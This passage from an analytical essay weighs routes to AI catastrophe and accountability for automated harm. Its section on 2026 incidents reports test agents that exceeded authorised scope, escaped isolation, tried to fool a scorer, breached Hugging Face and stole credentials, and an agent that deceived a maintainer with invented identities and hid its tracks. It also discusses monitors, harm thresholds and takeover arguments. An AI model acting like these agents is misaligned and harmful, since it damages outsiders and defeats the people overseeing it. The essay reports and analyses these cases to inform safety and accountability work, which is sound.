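Weak links would delay the economic part of this process. People who do the scarce remaining tasks can earn more, as radiologists have, and workers who can stop production by going on strike still have influence. Kulveit and colleagues include a model in which wages rise at first and collapse only later, though still before automation is complete. The economic part therefore needs nearly as much automation as explosive growth does. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that gradual scenarios like this one assume uninterrupted technological progress. The political part could come sooner, because a government needs only enough income from AI to stop relying on its citizens' taxes.

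Andrew Critch described a related process among companies in his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. Companies first buy software that helps their managers, then software that replaces them. The companies that automate most completely grow fastest and increasingly trade with one another, forming what Critch calls a "production web" of mines, power stations, factories and chip makers. For a while they produce things people want, but people gradually lose the ability to tell whether the web as a whole is serving them, and no company can slow down without losing its business to another. The web keeps expanding until it uses up resources that people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water.

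The companies' systems run unattended and choose their own means. Even if each system is pursuing the profits its owners asked for, the web of companies heads towards an outcome nobody chose. It would be hard to find a culprit, because replacing any one company or its software would leave the others competing as before.

Critch thinks AI safety should focus on this kind of problem, but Carlsmith disagrees. He says he would feel substantially better if each AI reliably did what its designers intended, though he does not argue for this. One argument in his favour is that reliable AI could warn governments about the danger and help them negotiate limits. But a clear warning is not always enough. Fishing fleets have depleted stocks they knew were shrinking, because a boat that held back left more fish for the others.

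Regulation is a more practical solution. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor note that competition made steamboats, meatpacking plants and clothing factories dangerous until regulators forced companies to bear the costs of poor safety. They see no straightforward reason for countries to race each other in the same way, since the harm from poor regulation falls mainly on the country responsible. That reasoning does not apply to the production web, because a country whose companies used up shared resources would get the profits while the whole world suffered the loss. Any limit would therefore have to be international.

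### Many small harms, or one attacker

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one. In the second, many smaller harms gradually weaken a society until it cannot survive a shock that it would once have overcome. For example, a country might not survive an attack that brought down its electricity grid if people no longer believed official advice, most hospitals relied on one software supplier, and politicians could not agree on emergency spending. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of risk as unintentional and stresses that it does not come from a single agent or defining event.

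Human-configured systems could do much of this damage. People can set up the social media feeds that spread false claims and the surveillance systems that erode rights, and human attackers can cause the final shock. Agents might speed up the decline, but the argument doesn't depend on them. People might fail to correct the decline because each harm looks tolerable and no regulator is responsible for adding them up.

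The argument lacks a convincing reason for the collapse to be permanent. Countries have rebuilt after wars, famines and financial crises, often with help from places that escaped the worst. For humanity never to recover, the weakness would have to be worldwide and ruin the institutions that people use to rebuild. Shared software makes simultaneous failures in many countries more plausible, but these failures need not be permanent.

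People could deliberately use an AI with no autonomy to cause a catastrophe. Jones imagines someone using a future chatbot to design a virus that is deadlier than Ebola and causes no symptoms for three months. By the time anyone noticed the virus, it would be too late to contain. The attacker would have to design the virus, obtain the materials, produce it and release it. An AI that only answers questions could help with the design and with problems in the laboratory, while the attacker chose the aim and the steps. An AI's ability to choose its own steps would matter more in a cyberattack, because software can carry out every stage.

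An attacker needs more than advice, however, and the other stages of an attack offer chances to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can make a model refuse every harmful request, because harm depends on context. A model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or fraud. They would put the main defences at the other steps an attacker must take, for example by screening the purchases needed to make a biological weapon.

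*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum reply to their essay, calls biological attack the most concrete catastrophic risk. It claims that current models already give meaningful help, and that governments will have this ability even if safeguards keep it from most other people. AI Frontiers' *We're Failing to Evaluate How Biologists Could Misuse AI* (2026) says that most studies of the risk test whether AI helps novices with biological tasks, and warns that experts with AI could be far more dangerous. Experts already have the practical skills that novices lack, so AI could greatly help an expert even if tests on novices show little benefit.

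### What would removing agency achieve?

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper by the Turing Award-winning AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and several colleagues, proposes one way to avoid power-seeking AI. It describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to account for data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would express uncertainty, so the system would give weight to several plausible theories instead of treating one as certain. If asked whether a drug would damage the liver, it would estimate the probability without preferring either outcome.

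Bengio and his colleagues also want to use Scientist AI to supervise ordinary agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and the system would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold. People would configure this safeguard, and they could set the threshold badly. If it were 1 in 10,000, an agent that took a million actions just below it would be expected to cause almost 100 harms. The threshold would have to be far stricter for irreversible harms.

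If the design worked, it would block misaligned power-seeking, because the system would have no aims to pursue. Carlsmith gives two reasons to doubt that such a system would be easy to build. First, planning can appear in systems whose designers did not want it. A system trained to make very good predictions might do better by planning which information to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow, and its designers might not be able to tell.

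The other reason is that people can build a planner from parts that do not plan. Carlsmith gives the example of automating a chief executive. One program proposes plans, another predicts their earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. The combined system aims to raise earnings, though none of the programs does so alone. Someone could similarly ask Scientist AI which action would best achieve a goal, have other software carry it out, and repeat the process.

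Removing agency would do much less to reduce dangers that come from people. An attacker could still ask Scientist AI about a virus, so it would need rules about whom to help, as other models do. Bengio and his colleagues accept that their proposal would not by itself prevent people from misusing AI, and that governments would have to deal with that separately. The dangers of coups and gradual disempowerment would shrink if every AI only answered questions, because plotters would still need soldiers and employers would still need workers. But a company that built Scientist AI could not stop its rivals from building agents, and competition gives them reasons to do so.

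### Why one broken link can be enough

Jones gives an economic reason to take these human-directed dangers seriously. Large gains in growth require companies to automate nearly all the weak links in the economy, but damaging just one link can do great harm. In his example, a bad actor uses an AI with superhuman programming ability to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory, though the same AI might add little to growth.

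In the weak-link equation, if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, unlimited software would raise output by only about 2%, but losing 99% of it would cut output to 1 ÷ (0.98 + 0.02/0.01), or about 34% of its old level. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts a physical example, the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber seals that had become brittle in the cold destroyed it in 1986, however well its other parts worked.

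This calculation overstates the danger in two ways. First, people repair broken links and find substitutes, so a fall in output need not last. Second, an attack is also a chain of tasks and fails if the attacker cannot complete one of them, so weak links also protect society. But an attack requires far fewer tasks than an economy does, so AI might help an attacker complete the missing ones long before it could transform growth. A human-configured or advisory system could then contribute to a catastrophe while the economy still looked normal.

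Jones's slides describe a second kind of existential risk, which he calls "alien intelligence". He compares it to learning that a spaceship is near Pluto and heading for Earth, and quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell's question about how people could keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. Unlike the danger from bad actors, this risk requires AI with aims of its own. Slow growth and limited autonomy would therefore be poor evidence that bad actors posed no danger.

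### Is the danger too speculative?

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that research may show the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid's course was already set, and further measurement showed whether it would hit. A 10% chance of nuclear war would be different, because it would mostly reflect events that nobody can know in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing the uncertainty about misalignment a priority.

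*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the risk is closer to that of nuclear war, because it depends on billions of decisions about deployment and on people who misuse AI. Each side seems partly right. Research could settle whether a given training method produces power-seeking objectives. But whether a company under pressure from rivals would deploy such a system anyway is much more like a question about war.

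Even a speculative risk may justify a large research budget if the research has a fair chance of reducing it, so Narayanan and Kapoor's uncertainty does not rule one out. Jones assumes that Americans value avoiding a death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's output per person, or about 5% of national output a year if spread over two decades. He acknowledges that this simple calculation ignores how well the spending would work, and says that about a third of 1%, or $100 billion, is easy to justify.

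Their more direct reply is that systems must prove themselves before organisations give them power over anything important. A robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down long before they let it run a factory. This is a good answer to stories about machines that take instructions too literally, but a weaker one to the concern that a system could behave well in tests and badly once it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers have advantages, including that they can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI to detect lies. Those advantages are real, but developers cannot yet rely on them to expose every deception.

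*AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that organisations have already given AI consequential access, citing the US armed forces' wide use of AI and the Pentagon's request for unrestricted use of Anthropic's frontier model for "all lawful purposes". This does not contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who set military AI aside, but it means their reassurance does not cover the area where mistakes could be deadliest. The reply also argues that companies racing to build the most capable AI may tolerate errors if that lets them move faster.

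Even perfect testing would do little to prevent catastrophes in which AI follows orders, because a system that reliably obeyed would pass every test. A coup leader would want such a system, and employers would most readily use reliable systems to replace people. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about concentrated power, mass surveillance and democratic decline, and consider them more important than misalignment if AI is a normal technology. But they think these systemic harms are unlikely to be existential, and they cite the Industrial Revolution, which brought harsh working conditions and upheaval without ending civilisation.

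Kulveit and colleagues would answer that the Industrial Revolution left employers and states dependent on people, who could strike, vote and rebel. The precedent is reassuring only while that dependence lasts. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast about human work implies that it will last, which would make gradual disempowerment unlikely. If the forecast is wrong, they lose their main reason to think systemic harms will stop short of catastrophe.

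The table compares the routes. "Essential" means that the route would fail without that kind of autonomy.

| Route | Unattended operation | Choice of means | Choice of aims | What could prevent correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned power-seeking | Helps | Essential | Essential | The AI resists |
| Seizure of power by a small group | Essential | Essential | Not needed | Those in control benefit |
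| Gradual disempowerment | Essential | Essential | Not needed, except in the most extreme version | Institutions no longer depend on people |
| Production web | Essential | Essential | Not needed in any single system | Companies that slow down lose business |
| Accumulative risk | Helps | Not needed | Not needed | Nobody adds up the harms |
| Deliberate misuse | Helps | Helps, especially in cyberattacks | Not needed | The harm spreads too fast |

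## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 add to the evidence?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. Over the following weeks, other organisations disclosed that agents had acted against outsiders during tests. These incidents are relevant to whether autonomy adds a kind of harm that isn't explained by how people configure AI systems. People had made choices that left room for damage, and the agents then did things no one had asked for.

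Much of the public evidence on the Hugging Face breach is in two reports of 26 August, a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the METR report, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts included the agents' chains of thought, which are the working notes a model writes before it acts. METR relies on these notes when it says that an agent "believed" or "wanted" something.

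### What OpenAI had set

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. Each agent had to retrieve hidden data from a target program by exploiting one specified flaw, and was told that it would fail if it used any other method. The agents ran in isolated environments, and OpenAI did not intend them to reach the internet or one another.

OpenAI's other choices made a failure of isolation more dangerous. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. It also left out the standing instructions and automatic review that come with its products. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, gave some of them enough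 computing power to work for days, and let them download software through a shared service.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible, though OpenAI had not meant them to be. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

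### What the agents did

On 8 July an agent that had judged its task impossible found it could leave messages on the shared service, and asked for ideas. Three hours later 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents coordinated the others and assigned them work, and at least 19 set up cryptographic signatures so others could check who had sent a message.

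Much of this work aimed to fool the software that scored the test. Agents had worked out the hidden data within hours, but they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got it. Hundreds of them spent days trying to get past this check. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI's version did not include it, and the agents could have passed by submitting the data.

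The agents turned to Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. On 11 July they got into the company's systems. Less than 13 hours after first running their own commands on one server, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 servers, took passwords and keys, copied private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used systems or accounts belonging to customers of two other companies.

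*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace its credentials, but found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets. The company's investigators could not rely on commercial AI models to analyse the attack because their safety filters did not distinguish investigators from attackers. They used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead. The filters that OpenAI had switched off for its test can therefore also hinder defenders.

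### Did the agents choose their own aims?

The agents chose their own means, and many recognised that they were exceeding their authority. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another called the attack out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner for access, because that would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security). But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

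It is harder to decide whether the agents chose their own aims. OpenAI would not have accepted a break-in at another company as a way to serve its goal, so in that sense the agents departed from the aims they were given. The departure was narrow, though, because most of them were still trying to pass the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the breach, likewise said in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

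Several agents went further, risking or ending their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer behaved, sometimes after other agents had pressured them. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, but nobody had asked these agents to serve a group they had only just discovered.

METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest. The motives identified included access to the scorer or information about it for 97 agents, a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials for 66, and helping other agents for 21. These figures are rough because METR had little time to check them and GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack.

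The agents' interest in credentials fits Carlsmith's argument that access is useful for almost any objective. It is weaker evidence for the misaligned power-seeking he fears, because METR reports no objective beyond the test and the other agents working on it. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

OpenAI traced some of the behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it and earned a reward, so training reinforced the copying. Over the runs that produced the main model, the rewards OpenAI chose made both cheating and unauthorised probing of computer systems more common, although OpenAI did not choose those habits.

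### How people missed the warnings

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. After a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 4 July the agents' heavy use knocked the shared service offline, and staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff rebuilt the service, tightened access to it and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again by the next day.

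OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

Hugging Face ended the attack on 13 July by cutting off the agents' access. It announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It did not connect the attack with its own test until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had stopped the agents.

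### The UK tests

A smaller incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, allows some comparison between models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet, targeting real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. It had not told them to avoid social engineering, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules.

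In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several identities to press a maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

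Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to. AISI cannot yet tell to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional exercise.

Unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of 44 with other models. These figures may overstate how much the models differ, because later agents built on what an earlier one had left behind, and the faulty prompt may have affected some models more than others. But AISI also found that some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

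*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, April 2026) varied the surroundings more systematically, measuring how 12 features of a test environment affected unsanctioned behaviour across 23 models. Six of the features were strategic, and these accounted for about half of the effect. This supports the view that settings matter, but also suggests that sloppy test design is only part of the explanation.

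Because AISI has no model to sell, its findings make it unlikely that the developers staged the incidents to show off their models. Some commentators had suspected this, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

### Anthropic's tests and Amazon's outage

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. A badly configured test could lead agents to mistake real organisations for practice targets. If that happened here, the settings explain most of the harm, but if the agents recognised the targets as real, the case is closer to the attack on Hugging Face.

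An outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was linked to the company's coding agent Kiro. Amazon blamed human error over permissions, meaning that someone had given the agent too much access. Permissions limit the damage an agent can do, but the agent still selects which permitted actions to take. A fixed script with the same access would have done only what its author wrote.

### Bad settings or unauthorised choices?

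One interpretation is that the tests were badly configured and better settings would have prevented these incidents. Another is that the incidents are evidence that agents will choose unauthorized methods that no list of settings anticipates. The table applies both interpretations to the same facts.

| What happened | If bad settings explain it | If the agents' choices add something |
|---|---|---|
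| Agents with unsolved tasks did most of the cheating | A properly checked test would have removed the motive | Ordinary work includes impossible tasks too, and some UK agents overstepped when theirs was solvable |
| OpenAI and AISI had switched off filters | Companies do not sell the models in this form | Filters limit what agents can do, but the agents still chose to attack outsiders |
| ExploitGym's instructions ruled out other methods | The instructions did not fit tasks that nobody could solve | Agents understood the limit and overrode it |
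| OpenAI repaired its shared service in early July | The repair was incomplete, and staff had ignored earlier alerts | Agents found another way out within about a day of restarting |
| A maintainer rejected the malicious code | Ordinary human review worked | The agent had already tried to deceive the reviewer |

The best evidence that the settings were to blame comes from an experiment OpenAI ran after the breach. Giving its models the instructions and surrounding software used in its products could reduce their tendency to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Both results are OpenAI's own, and it describes the experiments as preliminary.

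Even a hundredfold reduction leaves some risk when a company runs so many agents. If 2% of 30,000 agents would attack an outside system, the reduction would cut their number from 600 to six. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents changed course after one agent posted a working method, so six might be enough to start an attack. But agents with the better settings would also be less likely to join in.

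The two readings are compatible. Different settings would probably have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but nobody could have predicted from the settings that Hugging Face would be the victim, or that agents would attack it to learn about a check that did not exist. By contrast, anyone who knew Robodebt's averaging formula could have calculated, before any letters went out, which people with irregular earnings would receive a false debt, and removing the formula ended the harm.

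Autonomy therefore seems to add harm that people cannot predict from the configuration, and that may continue after a particular fault is fixed. That is a reason to rely less on lists of forbidden actions and more on limits to what an agent can access. Narayanan and Kapoor already recommend such limits, and the incidents make their proposals more urgent.

They can also cite much of the evidence for their own view. Most of these failures arose in tests meant to find problems before release, and many of the causes were familiar security lapses, such as a shared login and an alarm that nobody acted on. AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Because the testers had removed safeguards and chosen hard cyber tasks, the incidents are weak evidence of how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

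Their critics can reply that the harm was not confined to the tests. Agents reached outside organisations before their operators noticed, and an outsider ended the most serious attack. AISI itself warns that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A maintainer who receives hundreds of plausible contributions a day might not examine each one as carefully.

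### Who has answered for the incidents?

OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) recounts that until then the public knew only that an autonomous system had performed tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the main research model and models derived from it. It has since restricted internet access from its research systems and extended automated monitoring of agents' chains of thought. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they receive an urgent alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false.

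Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The article also predicted that the incident would raise questions about liability, which a lack of intent does not settle. California already bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, and the alerts of May and June make it harder to argue that there is a responsibility gap because nobody could have foreseen trouble.

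Outside scrutiny has been limited. METR took no payment for its investigation, but it agreed the seven questions with OpenAI, which set the dates and could redact non-public information. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training and the planned fixes. The Decoder reported that, shortly before the agreement, METR had called for broader investigations into whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR's work meets only part of the definition of accountability, because METR can explain what happened but cannot impose consequences.

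US officials have more power to do so. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (September 2026). On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed an industry-wide investigation that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The investigation may not be a response to the breach, since it began before OpenAI disclosed its role, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026).

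The companies' own restrictions have had more visible effects so far. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. AISI stopped its evaluation within an hour of the alert and is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an agent during a test.

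OpenAI's changes did not prevent another failure. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run, then announced a pause in all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Holding back a commercial product for that reason is the kind of restraint Narayanan and Kapoor predict, but it took several failures to bring about.

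## When people configure the system, who should answer for the harm?

Systems configured by people are less likely to produce surprises like the targeting of Hugging Face, which nobody at OpenAI chose. If such systems are enough to transform society, each harm they cause should be traceable to somebody's choice. But several people usually make those choices, and the person who made the fewest is often blamed.

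### What each person knew and could change

Suppose a welfare office buys a fraud model that wrongly flags a claimant, and she loses a month's payments. At least four parties contributed to the harm. It seems fair to place the most responsibility on those who could have foreseen and prevented it.

| Who | What they set | What they could know | What they could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager | The goal, the cut-off and what follows a flag | How many people each cut-off reaches | The cut-off, almost at once |
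| The vendor | The type of model and its default settings | Test results and complaints from other customers | The model, for every customer |
| The office, as deployer | The purchase, staffing and route of appeal | Complaints and appeal results over many years | Whether to keep using the system |
| The caseworker who signs | Very little | The file in front of her | One decision, given time and authority |

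A manager who changes the cut-off can work out how many more people will get a letter and order a trial to see how many of them are honest. She has a better defence if the fault is deep in the model or a minister had already promised the savings.

The vendor sees the same model used in many places, so it can spot a fault that looks like bad luck to each of its customers. But it usually knows less than they do about what happens after the model flags someone. A score that does no harm when a customer uses it to decide whom to telephone can be ruinous when it is used to stop someone's rent money.

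The deployer receives the complaints, so it can see signs that a setting is faulty. If 60 of every 100 people who appeal win, something is probably wrong with the setting, even though people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. A manager in her second week may honestly not know about a fault that claimants have been reporting for three years, but her employer can't use ignorance as an excuse.

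The caseworker's name is on the letter, but she sees one file at a time, so she can't tell whether the model is wrong about one honest person in a hundred or one in ten.

### Many hands, and blaming the computer

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, returns to her argument. She had identified four obstacles to accountability: responsibility is spread across many people (the problem of "many hands"), developers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and software companies own their products while disclaiming liability for them in their terms of service.

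The problem of many hands arises at several levels. In a company, different teams write the parts of a program, no single person makes every decision about it, and it depends on other programs and hardware that can also fail. Machine learning involves even more people. One group defines the task and gathers the data, another chooses a type of model, and a third trains many versions and keeps whichever scores best on a chosen measure. Many developers also start from a model that a large company trained for general use. If the welfare model penalises people who have recently moved, the cause could be the old investigation files, the decision to include addresses, or a component from another company. Cooper and colleagues think that tracing such causes is a technical problem that people can solve.

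Nissenbaum likened blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, because the bullet helped cause the death but had no intentions. For the same reason, Cooper and colleagues object to the popular phrase "accountable algorithms", which shifts responsibility from the people who build and run the software to the software itself.

Machine learning also makes the excuse about bugs more plausible, because every statistical model makes some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine software that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy, whose developers can describe each misdiagnosis as expected. But someone still decided that this error rate was acceptable. If the model wrongly flags 1% of honest people, somebody accepted that about 9,800 of them would end up in our claimant's position, even though nobody at the welfare office singled her out.

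Cooper and colleagues combine Nissenbaum's account with one by Mark Bovens, who co-wrote the study of the Dutch agencies. In Bovens's account, someone must answer to a forum, such as a court or a parliamentary committee, but need not be the person at fault. A society can assign the duty to whoever is best placed to explain the decision or pay for the damage. This makes the problem of many hands less serious for accountability than for moral blame, because a claimant could get an explanation and compensation from the welfare office before anyone established whose mistake it was.

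### The person nearest the accident

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, explains why blame so often falls on someone like the caseworker. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought the system had too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers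 had also tolerated weeks of trouble from the clogged pipe that started the accident, and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. US safety investigators had criticised her inattention and the company's weak supervision of its drivers.

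The operators in these cases did make mistakes, and Elish chose the cases to illustrate an idea, so they do not show how often blame is misplaced. Robodebt fits the pattern poorly because a royal commission examined the conduct of ministers and senior officials, but few people harmed by software get such an inquiry. Early news reports on Three Mile Island relied on press releases from the plant's management, the state governor and the regulator. People continued to blame operator error even after expert reports gave a more complicated explanation.

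### Can reviewers do what the rules assume?

Laws often make matters worse for the caseworker by treating her as the safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials be free to ignore it, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that they all assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, and that the evidence suggests people can't do so reliably. The policies also do harm by making a faulty system look safe enough to adopt and by letting agencies and vendors pass responsibility to the person operating it.

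Green describes a case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a man after face recognition software misidentified him. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work. But he also estimated that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if officers relied on it alone, and his department had chosen to use it.

A reviewer may be able to do little, as in the earlier example of the welfare office. Its software produced 25,800 flags a year, and 38% of them were mistakes. Three caseworkers who each work 1,600 hours a year would have about 11 minutes for each file. A caseworker who approved every flag would be right 62% of the time, so her experience might give her little reason to stop.

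*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant experiment, which European Commission researchers ran with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants chose one person from each of 12 pairs of real people who had earlier done a sums test or a lending game. Some participants decided alone. Others received recommendations from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI, which strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

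The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because the professionals overrode some of its recommendations in line with their own preferences. Human review therefore failed to correct the unfair setting and partly undid the fair one. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

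The participants earned more if the person they picked performed well, so those who suspected bias still had a financial reason to accept the recommendation. That limits what we can learn from the experiment about reviewers whose only job is to prevent discrimination. But recruiters and lenders face a similar conflict. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

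Some evidence is more favourable to human review. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested reviewers who checked debt claims that courts decide without hearing from the debtor. AI help raised accuracy by about ten percentage points on the task that unassisted reviewers found hardest, which involved checking the date of the last payment against the time limit for suing. Reviewers tended to rely too much on the AI when it was wrong, but the effect was small.

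Judges, too, sometimes override software. According to the review *Man and machine* (2026), judges in one trial followed a risk tool's recommendations about 70% of the time, and several other studies found frequent overrides. In one study, some judges outperformed the algorithm. But overrides can also introduce bias, and the review cites evidence that they may have led to longer sentences for Black defendants. The welfare caseworker is in a much weaker position than a judge, who has training, independence and a hearing in which to question people.

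These findings may not transfer well to ordinary offices. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. An organisation can, however, test its own reviewers. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where reviewers cannot, in practice, exercise independent judgement. It proposes checking whether they have enough expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection from their employer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that their training include cases known to be wrong, and that overriding the software not damage their careers.

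The welfare office could also mix 50 files it knows were wrongly flagged into the caseworkers' normal work. If the caseworkers approved 40 of those flags, review would be catching about 20% of mistakes, and about 7,800 of the 9,800 wrongful flags would go through each year. The office could then hardly present the caseworker's signature as a safeguard. This test would still miss people the software should have flagged but didn't. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers at all. No nurse could have corrected the health-needs software's decision to pass over a patient whose name never appeared on a list.

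### Vague goals and dishonesty

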